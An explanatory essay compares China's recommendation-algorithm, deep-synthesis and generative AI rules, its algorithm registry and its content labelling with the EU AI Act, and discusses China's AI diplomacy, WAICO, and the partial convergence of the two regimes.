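# China's AI regulations as a rival model to the EU AI Act

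## What do China's AI rules require, and how do they differ from the EU AI Act?

Between 2021 and 2023, the Chinese government issued three sets of binding national rules on artificial intelligence (AI): one for recommendation algorithms, one for synthetic media and one for generative AI. The European Union (EU) instead adopted a single large law, the AI Act, in 2024. Commentators often describe the two approaches as rival models for AI regulation worldwide, because both governments acted before most others and few large technology companies can ignore either market.

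In that debate, the Brussels effect means the spread of EU rules abroad, either because companies follow them worldwide (de facto) or because governments copy them (de jure). The Beijing effect means China's influence on digital governance abroad, mainly through the infrastructure and technology that Chinese companies supply.

China's rules are much less familiar than the EU AI Act. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan (2023) complained that foreign commentators tend to dismiss the rules as meaningless or use them as a political prop, in both cases without reading the text.

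### Which came first

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before China had drafted its rules on recommendation algorithms, but China's rules took effect first. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party-state body that controls online content, released its draft on 27 August 2021 (translated in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2021) and finalized the rules four months later. They bound companies from March 2022, almost three years before the AI Act's first prohibitions applied. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European debate and were annoyed that slow progress in Brussels left them without a foreign example to work from.

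| Rule | First draft | Final text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (China) | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis (China) | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI (China) | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| AI Act (EU) | April 2021 | June 2024 | 1 August 2024, with duties phased in from February 2025 |

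The instruments also differ in legal rank. The Chinese ones are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue. They are binding but rank below national laws. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the AI Act as an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

### The three Chinese rules

**Recommendation algorithms.** The rules apply to anyone who uses algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the final version lists five types of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches, or dispatch and make decisions. The rules therefore cover short-video feeds, search engines, and the software that assigns orders to food-delivery riders.

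Much of the text concerns what people see. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and promote suitable material in the most visible places, such as front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows. They must maintain a database for identifying unlawful content, and when they find any, they must stop its spread, keep records and report it to the authorities. They may not fabricate news, create fake likes or accounts, or manipulate search rankings to sway public opinion.

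Other articles resemble European consumer law. Users can switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a platform has given them. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give them an explanation. Providers may not steer minors towards addiction, and they must take account of older users' needs, including protection from fraud. Platforms that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest, including through the design of the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay and hours. Sellers may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their buying habits. DigiChina notes that the final version dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags.

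According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, the rules pushed platforms to add the off switch, but many provisions are too vague to enforce, including the duty to spread "positive energy".

**Deep synthesis** is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The rules on it were mainly a response to deepfakes. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) gives them in English. They cover the companies that offer such services, the firms that supply them with technology, and the users. App stores must also check that a service has completed its filing and security assessment.

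China's rules require providers to attach a technical mark that does not interfere with use to everything users generate or edit with their services. Providers must also add a conspicuous label where the output could confuse or mislead the public. The listed cases include chatbots that imitate people, cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. Nobody may delete, alter or hide the mark or the label.

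Real-name registration is the requirement that differs most from European practice. Providers must verify each user's identity, for instance through a mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish. They must also review user inputs and system outputs, by machine or by hand, and act against users who break the rules, up to closing their accounts. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. Services must adhere to "the correct political direction", and no one may use them to make fake news.

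**Generative AI.** The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and soon decided they were not enough. The interim measures that followed cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they leave out much industrial and laboratory AI.

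The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, hold a provider responsible as the *producer* of the content its model generates, so it cannot present itself as a neutral host for output that users prompt. The content must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and the measures prohibit incitement to subvert the state, separatism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, among many other things.

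The measures also cover how AI models are developed. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must take effective steps to improve the data's accuracy and diversity, a softer standard than in the April 2023 draft. They must also prevent discrimination by race, sex, age, faith and several other traits. Providers must give people who label training data clear rules and training, and spot-check their work. They may not collect unnecessary personal information from users or unlawfully keep records that identify them, and they must answer users' requests to see, correct or delete their data. For labels on AI-generated content, the measures refer to the deep synthesis rules.

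### The algorithm registry and the security assessment

All three rules rely on the algorithm registry, a government database where providers of certain algorithms must report how they train and use them. The recommendation rules created the registry, and the other two reuse it.

The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly the power to shape what people think or to move them to act together. None of the three rules defines either phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds that in practice the duty covers all AI services open to the public in China, including those built abroad.

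The same trigger also requires providers to assess security, and their own assessment is the core document in the filing. The CAC supplies templates for seven categories of algorithm, so a ranking system must address bias and manipulation, while a generative service must address national security and misinformation. The provider also submits its licence, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, and a description of the product, including its monthly active users and its protections for young people. Officials can also do their own assessment and set a deadline for fixing any problems they find.

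The public sees very little of this information. The CAC releases the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its main purpose and a filing number. It publishes these in batches as downloadable Word documents, with no searchable site. Pi and colleagues conclude that the registry serves regulatory control far more than public transparency, which seems right, since the state collects much more than it publishes.

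The filing procedure is light on paper but stricter in practice. A provider must file within ten working days after starting its service, and the authorities have 30 working days to issue a number if the documents are complete. The provider must also report changes within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. But Pi and colleagues describe filing as a condition of entering the market, and some app stores now refuse new listings without a number. Sheehan found companies that had made more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm inside it. Officials may not be able to check what they receive, since CAC representatives reportedly showed little grasp of the technical details in early meetings with companies.

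Since 2023, a separate and more demanding procedure has developed for large models. Their providers must also submit service agreements, data-labelling rules, lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions. They then go through rounds of consultation and testing with the CAC's local office, a process for which Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis. A company that connects its app to another provider's filed model only needs to register with the local office.

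China counts registered algorithms and generative AI services separately. By November 2025 the algorithm registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and generative AI accounted for nearly 88% of them. Sixty-four generative services completed their filing in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, for a total of 748. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, with a further 955 apps or functions registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). So the system has not kept Chinese companies from launching chatbots in large numbers. Some local governments pay for filings, and Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan per registered algorithm.

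### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act sorts AI by the risk of its use. Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, set out its main parts:

- **Banned uses.** The Act prohibits a short list of practices outright, such as social scoring and systems that manipulate people in harmful ways.
- **High-risk systems.** These include AI for hiring, credit decisions, education and policing. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, arrange human oversight and monitor performance after the sale.
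- **Transparency duties.** People must learn when they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated content must carry a mark.
- **General-purpose AI models.** This is the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Their developers must document them, inform the companies that build on them and comply with copyright law. Models that pose "systemic risk" carry extra duties.

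The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending regulation, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

In the EU, the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most of the rest. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. China's rules on recommendation algorithms cap fines at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), but they also refer to other laws with heavier penalties, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of turnover. Chinese providers have most reason to fear an order to suspend their service.

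The AI Act binds public authorities as well as companies, and some of its strictest provisions concern the police. China's three rules cover companies that serve the public and place no comparable limits on the state's own use of AI.

### One chatbot, two launches

Suppose a company has trained a large language model and wants to offer the same general-purpose chatbot to consumers in Shanghai and Paris.

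In China, most of the work comes before release. The company first has to test the model against a national standard on the safety of generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. An English version is available in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University. The code GB/T marks a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. The compliance consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions lists these pass marks:

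- *Training data:* reviewers check 4,000 items by hand, and an automated scan covers a 10% sample, of which more than 98% must comply.
- *Answers:* the model takes 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- *Refusals:* the model faces 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and must correctly refuse at least 95% of them.

The company also needs a bank of test questions covering all 31 of the standard's risk categories and a library of sensitive keywords, which it must update weekly. It then submits the model to the local CAC office with the documents described above, answers officials' questions and waits. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the wait there averages two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The company also files its algorithm in the registry.

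Once the chatbot is live, it must display the model's name and filing number. The company must verify users' identities, label the output, screen both questions and answers, and run a complaints channel. If the chatbot produces something illegal, the company must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and tell the authorities. The company could not avoid these rules by serving Chinese users from Paris, since the CAC can have a non-compliant foreign service blocked.

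No authority has to approve the chatbot before the Paris launch. The company checks that the chatbot involves no banned practice. As the developer of a general-purpose model, it also prepares technical documentation, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and secure the model against theft. It can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that it complies. The chatbot must tell users that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and mark its output in a form that software can detect.

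After release, the company must keep the documentation current and answer the AI Office's requests. Only a developer whose model poses systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act sets no pass mark for the chatbot's answers, has no equivalent of China's political content rules, and does not require the company to identify its users.

The EU requires more than China if the company sells the chatbot to employers for screening job applicants. The EU classes that use as high-risk, and once the postponed duties apply, the company will have to complete a formal conformity assessment before it sells the product. The three Chinese rules have no high-risk category. The generative AI measures might not cover a tool that an employer uses only internally, because it does not serve the public.

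Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly Chinese officials hold companies to the numbers. The introduction to CSET's translation of *Cybersecurity Technology* says it is doubtful that the standard's more stringent measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Vertical and horizontal regulation

Sheehan calls the Chinese approach vertical and iterative. A vertical rule covers one application of a technology, while a horizontal law covers all of them, as the AI Act tries to do. He adds that no regulation is purely one or the other. For example, China's recommendation rules range from social media feeds to the waiting times that a delivery app predicts, and the AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

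How the rules are updated matters at least as much as what they cover. When a Chinese regulator decides that a rule has gaps, it issues another. The deep synthesis rules applied only to services provided over the internet, and their labels suited fake videos better than chatbot text, so the CAC released a new draft within five months of finishing them. The registry made this easier because each new rule could rely on a system that companies already used and officials were learning to run. This speed leaves companies with overlapping duties and some confusion about which text governs what, drawbacks that Sheehan says Chinese regulators accept. The EU's single law gives companies one set of definitions and risk categories across the whole economy, but changing it requires new legislation, as the 2026 amendment did.

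China has continued to issue rules for specific uses of AI. Its rules on AI services that imitate human companionship took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Sheehan expected such rules to lead eventually to a law covering AI as a whole, because China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing a national AI law. The government then postponed that law in favour of more piecemeal rules. In July 2026 its planning agency was still promising to speed up the law.

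## Is China competing to set the world's AI rules?

China wants a say in how the world governs AI, and it has pushed harder for one since 2023. But it does not seem to have written its first AI rules for other countries to copy. These aims are easy to confuse because the best-known account of digital regulation as a global contest treats a country's laws, companies and diplomacy as parts of a single model.

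### Bradford's three empires

That account comes from Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect". Her book *Digital Empires* (2023) and an essay drawn from it, *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, describe three powers that each regulate the digital economy in their own way and export their approach.

| Model | What regulation is for | What spreads abroad |
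|---|---|---|
| Market-driven (United States) | Free speech, an open internet and innovation, with little government involvement | The products and private power of American technology companies |
| State-driven (China) | Technological dominance, social stability and party control | Networks, data centres and surveillance systems that Chinese companies build |
| Rights-driven (EU) | Fundamental rights, democracy and a fair market | Rules that companies follow worldwide and governments copy |

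Bradford thinks the American model is losing its appeal, even among Americans, so she sees the important choice as between the European and Chinese models. She expects most democracies to lean towards Europe and authoritarian governments towards China.

In Bradford's account, Chinese influence begins when a country buys Chinese technology. A country that buys a Chinese 5G network also gets its technical standards. Later Chinese equipment is designed to work with that network, and Chinese vendors can usually maintain all of it, so the next contract tends to go to a Chinese company too. Price also attracts buyers. Bradford reports that a Chinese state bank lent Pakistan $124.7 million and waived most of the interest, and that Pakistan in return chose Huawei as its 5G supplier without competitive bidding. Some governments also buy from China because they want the surveillance technology.

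She gives two further reasons why the Chinese model appeals to other governments. The first is that it looks effective. When China fined the e-commerce company Alibaba a record $2.8 billion, the company accepted the penalty the same day, whereas European regulators can spend years in court. The second is that China has grown rich and technologically advanced without political freedom, which attracts rulers who do not want to allow it.

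Bradford's example of an AI rule that might spread is the AI Act, which was still a bill when she wrote. She expected it to bind developers who trained their systems on European data, even outside Europe, and thought few would want to retrain without that data. The final Act instead applies to AI that companies put on the EU market or whose output people use there, so it reaches foreign developers more through their European customers than through European data.

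Bradford's evidence of Chinese influence concerns network equipment, surveillance technology and some governments' imitation of Chinese censorship. Her essay does not mention China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and a government that wants Chinese technology and censorship does not necessarily want AI rules such as an algorithm registry.

### How a Chinese AI rule gets made

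Sheehan started from the rules themselves. He took the finished texts apart and traced their terms and provisions back to wherever they first appeared. From this he built a model of Chinese policymaking that he calls the "policy funnel", which has four layers:

1. Something changes in the economy, technology or society that calls for a new policy and also limits the options. The release of ChatGPT is one example.
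2. Xi Jinping's priorities and the Communist Party's ideology determine whether the change counts as a problem, and what kind of problem.
3. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue about what to do. Sheehan calls this layer the "world of ideas".
4. Party and state agencies write the rule, while competing with one another for influence over it.

Proposals can move back up the funnel as well as down. For the AI rules, Sheehan found most of the activity in the last two layers. He saw no sign that Xi had directed these rules in detail, although many foreigners assume that Xi makes every important decision. State media often credit Xi with such direction in other areas but did not do so here, and many provisions came from academics or think tanks.

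The protection for delivery workers in the recommendation rules is a good example, because it has no obvious connection with the CAC's usual work of controlling online content. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows it back to a magazine article. By 2020 about six million people were delivering food for Chinese apps, and Meituan and Ele.me had 98% of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, set delivery times and calculated pay, and competition between the two companies kept shortening the times. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders who ran red lights to meet their deadlines, and some who died. The article drew on years of research by Chinese labour sociologists, who had borrowed ideas from American scholars.

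The *Renwu* article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic, and state media joined in the criticism. In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies, including the CAC, told platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. The CAC then wrote the protection into Article 20 of its recommendation rules. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had prompted the provision.

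The rule had some effect on the companies. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan claimed in its registry filing that it now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Riders had less success when they tried to organise themselves, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

The subjects of the first two rules also came from domestic controversies. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his popular news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, soon replied that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Deepfakes became a public issue in February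 2019, when an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. In 2020 the research institute of the technology company Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name than "deepfakes", when the company had reason to fear heavy regulation of AI-generated media.

### Was global leadership a motive?

Sheehan concludes that the rules had three main goals. The most important was to make the technology serve the party's agenda, especially its control of information. The second was to deal with the effects of AI on people's lives in China, and the third was to help China become the world leader in developing AI. He treats leading the world in *regulating* AI, and being a model for other countries, as a "nice-to-have" with small benefits for China's businesses and reputation. Chinese leaders boast of having some of the first binding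 rules, and Sheehan thinks this misleads foreigners about why the rules exist.

As evidence, Sheehan points out that recommendation algorithms were marginal to the international debate on AI, and that hardly anyone outside China had heard of "deep synthesis". This is persuasive for the first two rules, because a government that wanted to lead the global debate in 2021 would hardly have started with news feeds and food-delivery times. It is less persuasive for the third, because by 2023 the whole world was discussing generative AI. The better evidence for that rule is how the draft changed. Chinese scholars and companies debated how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry, and the final version was much less restrictive. Those concerns are domestic, and they match the first and third goals Sheehan identifies.

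He also notes that the term "artificial intelligence" never appears in the recommendation rules. This is a weaker point, since a law can serve as a model without using the term. Still, a government seeking credit for the world's first AI rules would probably have used it.

The complaints of Chinese analysts who had hoped to learn from the AI Act first are more telling, because people racing to set a global standard do not usually complain that their rival is late. But senior leaders may have had aims they did not share with these analysts. Sheehan relies on published texts and conversations with people close to the drafting, so he is a good guide to how a provision got into a rule but a less certain one to what the leadership hoped to do with the rule afterwards.

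Rules made for domestic reasons can also have effects abroad. Sheehan expected China's rules to spread as default settings in exported Chinese technology, for instance in the content controls on language models used in Indonesia. So Bradford could be right about Chinese influence even if Sheehan is right about Chinese motives. Their disagreement is the narrower one of whether China promotes its rules. Bradford writes that the EU and China promote competing regulatory regimes, but Sheehan found little sign, up to mid-2023, that China was promoting its AI rules to anyone. Sheehan has the better evidence because he studied China's AI rules, while Bradford was mostly writing about other things.

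### Objections to the three-empires picture

Other critics have questioned Bradford's labels. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2025) reconsiders the American and European labels but agrees with the Chinese one. Li (2026) points out the variety within each regime.

China's AI rules give some support to both views. The duties to promote "mainstream" values and verify users' identities are clearly state-driven. But the right to switch off a personalised feed would fit in a European law, and the protection for delivery riders grew out of journalists' reporting and public anger. The Chinese state also doesn't always act as one body. The final rules on recommendation algorithms ban using them for unfair competition, which the draft did not. Sheehan thinks the antitrust regulator probably asked for the ban when it became a co-signatory.

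Some reviewers point to Brazil and India, which do not belong to any of the three empires. In her essay, Bradford places both countries between the democratic and authoritarian camps, and warns that they might move closer to China if the United States and the EU exclude them. This still defines them by the empire they might join. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes developing countries as more selective. They use some Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars, but they also value human rights safeguards, and they deal with whichever power helps them develop. Such a government can accept a Chinese data centre and still pass a European-style law.

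In her 2025 reply to critics, Bradford sensibly made some concessions about the United States and expressed concern about Europe's commitment to its own model. In 2023 she had thought it plausible that the United States would move towards the EU by passing new laws on privacy, competition and online content. Instead, as Basu recounts, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that America's priority was to win the AI race, and a year later American officials in New Delhi urged the world to adopt American AI technology at every level, including chips. The EU, meanwhile, has postponed part of the AI Act. These events do not look much like the two-way contest between Brussels and Beijing that Bradford foresaw in 2023.

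### China's AI diplomacy since 2023

Sheehan published his findings on China's motives in July 2023. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative three months later, and China has built on it since.

Basu describes China's main steps. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia lead a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that promotes training and cooperation on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance, with the UN as the "main channel" for global governance. The plan covers safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Li also proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

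Basu calls this a pivot. He writes that China used to seek influence mainly by exporting infrastructure, but now also wants to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance to favour state control. He expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among the members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. In May 2026, he wrote that developing countries had not yet backed the new organisation.

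On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Brazil, another founding member, sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV. By 9 November, Xinhua put the number of founding members at 38.

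WAICO is not fully running yet. Signing the agreement is only the first step. On 6 November 2026, China became the first country to ratify it, when the standing committee of its legislature approved it. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman was still talking about preparations. He promised that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building AI capacity in the Global South.

WAICO's announced purposes are broad. The agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter, meant to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a telecommunications body of mostly post-Soviet states, adds wider access to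 AI technology and services. These goals for cooperation don't amount to a power to make binding rules for members or their companies.

Sheehan's "nice-to-have" therefore looks out of date as a description of China's foreign policy. China founded WAICO, hosts it in Shanghai and ratified its treaty before any other country, so it clearly cares about leading on AI governance. But it could carry out this diplomatic programme in full without any country copying its domestic rules. Neither the action plan, as Basu describes it, nor WAICO's announced purposes include any call for governments to set up an algorithm registry, test chatbots before launch or verify users' identities. Serbia's membership shows that joining does little to commit a country to Chinese-style law, because Serbia is also a candidate to join the EU and will have to bring its laws into line with the EU's to get in.

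China's emphasis on national sovereignty also makes it awkward for China to press its own rules on others, since the principle implies that every state may govern AI as it sees fit. Instead, the principle protects China by giving other governments less standing to object to its censorship.

The programme could still come to promote the rules themselves. Training for foreign officials is an obvious place to teach Chinese regulatory methods, and WAICO might one day recommend standards modelled on China's. For now, though, Chinese institutions may see the United States, rather than the EU, as their main rival. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* cites a Chinese research institute that sees two paths for global AI governance: a Chinese-led one, based on WAICO and open-source technology, and an American-led one, based on export controls and exclusive blocs. On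 that view, the main dispute is over who gets access to advanced AI.

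## Are the Chinese and European systems converging?

The Chinese and European systems are converging only in part. China and the EU now share several legal tools, such as labels on AI-generated content and registers of AI systems, and both have loosened their rules to help companies compete. But they use these tools for different purposes, and neither shows any sign of adopting the other's view of what AI regulation is for. China also still requires far more of a company before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

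### Labels on AI-generated content

The two systems come closest on labelling. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes the kind of abuse they address, such as fake videos that cloned the voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, and drew more than 120 million views. Lei complained about such fakes at the 2025 session of China's legislature.

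China's labelling rules and Article 50 of the EU AI Act both use visible and machine-readable marks to identify AI-generated content.

| | China's labelling measures | Article 50 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from generators already on the market |
| Who adds the hidden mark | The service that generates the content | The provider of the generator |
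| Who adds the visible label | The service that generates the content | Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake or to write on matters of public interest |
| Platforms that carry the content | Must check for labels and preserve them | No duty under this article |
| Technical details | A mandatory national standard | A voluntary code of practice |

The European rules on visible labels have more exceptions. Under the code, artists and satirists can disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Publishers, such as newspapers, need not label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception makes sense where the press is independent.

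China gives platforms a much larger role in labelling than the EU does. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) summarises their duties to verify, disclose and preserve labels. A platform that finds no hidden mark in a file but detects signs of AI generation must tell users the content may be artificial. The hidden mark must identify the service that made the file. Since Chinese providers verify their users' identities, officials could in principle trace a file back to a person.

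The EU code aims more narrowly to help people tell real content from fake. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, it asks for content to be marked with both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata recording whether AI made or altered the content. Companies that sign the code must also offer a tool for detecting their marks. By August 2026 more than 180 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

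### Registers with different purposes

The EU will also have a register of high-risk systems. Companies will have to enter any AI they sell for a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and the public will be able to search most of the entries. Companies will have to register a system for one of these uses even if they conclude that it poses no significant risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced the information they have to provide in such cases.

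A shared tool is weak evidence of convergence, as Pi and colleagues found when they compared China's algorithm registry with Britain's. The British register covers algorithms that public bodies use themselves. Departments fill in a standard template and publish all of it on a searchable website. Registration has been compulsory for central government since February 2024, but nobody verifies the entries and departments face no penalty for failing to register. By 2025 the register held about eighty records.

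One entry in the British register describes a police tool for predicting domestic abuse and lists 46 risk factors, far more detail than the Chinese public can get about any registered algorithm. The police promised to add an impact assessment before using the tool, but had not done so by 2025. They had put the project on hold, which the entry did not mention. The British register therefore depends on outsiders to notice problems, while the Chinese one gives officials power over a company's access to the market.

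The EU database will cover private companies, as China's does, and be largely public, as Britain's is. But a company that registers will not be asking officials for permission to launch.

### The comprehensive law that China keeps postponing

China's system would move closer to the EU's if China adopted the single AI law that the State Council put on its legislative plan in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy links the law's delay to the government's renewed focus on economic growth.

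Legal scholars have continued to pursue the idea in their own drafts, which have no official status. Groups from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law wrote the first two, each about 30 pages long. A third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page draft on 9 April 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the research organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes its contents.

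Much of the Nanjing draft resembles the EU AI Act. It prohibits some uses, including the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful discrimination or surveillance. Its high-risk tier covers AI in education, employment, finance, healthcare, the courts and critical infrastructure. Unlike China's first three AI rules, the draft also gives rights to people affected by AI and limits the state's use of it.

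In the high-risk tier, the drafters have combined a European-looking structure with a Chinese concern about public opinion. The tier includes systems whose capacity for "social mobilization", deep synthesis or large-scale dissemination might cause systemic risk. "Social mobilization" is also one of the triggers for filing in China's algorithm registry.

The Nanjing scholars also have a different kind of law in mind. Their lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for a short "basic law" alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and public-sector use, with agencies still writing the detailed rules. China would keep its vertical rules and add a horizontal law.

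Chinese scholars have drafted unified AI laws with a European structure, but the government may not want one. In April 2026 two articles in state media opposed a unified law. One said conditions were "not ripe", and the other said such a law was "not advisable". They argued that it would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. The planning agency has promised to speed up the work, but China has not yet enacted such a law. The drafts show that the scholars find a European structure useful, but they are weak evidence of what the government will do.

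Meanwhile, the EU has taken a small step towards vertical regulation. The Omnibus exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to the EU's machinery law.

### Looser rules on both sides

China relaxed its generative AI rules before they took effect. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, a standard the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. The final version, from July, requires only effective steps to improve the data. The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a prohibited answer. The final version dropped this deadline and added the exemption for organisations that do not offer their AI to the public.

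Chinese scholars had held roundtables and published suggestions for softening the draft, and technology companies, especially Baidu, had lobbied quietly. The planning agency, whose main concern is the economy, signed the final measures directly after the CAC. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, expressed the prevailing view in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

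The Carnegie Endowment sees this as part of a cycle. When China's leaders believe that the country is technologically weak, they loosen control to encourage growth. When they feel strong, they tighten it again. The history divides into four periods:

- From 2017 to early 2020, China invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little.
- From 2020 to late 2022, confident in its technology and its economy, the government punished large technology companies and wrote its first two AI rules.
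- From late 2022 to early 2025, after ChatGPT had shown that China was behind and economic growth had slowed, it gave companies more room.
- Since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, the leadership has been more confident about technology, but the economy has remained weak.

This explanation fits the events, but there are few events to test it on. Until 2025, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so the earlier periods cannot show which one drives policy. The period since then is a better test, and the results so far are mixed. The labelling measures added duties, and officials reportedly began screening DeepSeek's potential investors, while some of its employees handed in their passports. But the government also softened its next major AI rule, on AI companions, before finalizing it.

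The cycle also leaves out a possible reason for the easing that has little to do with growth. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials may have decided chatbots are less dangerous than they first thought. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan does less damage to the party than a social media post that millions share.

In the EU, pressure to relax the rules led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

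The official reason was that the technical standards companies need to comply with the law were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. But the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the press release on the vote, also presents the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe. European governments, like China's, had come to worry that their rules would hold companies back.

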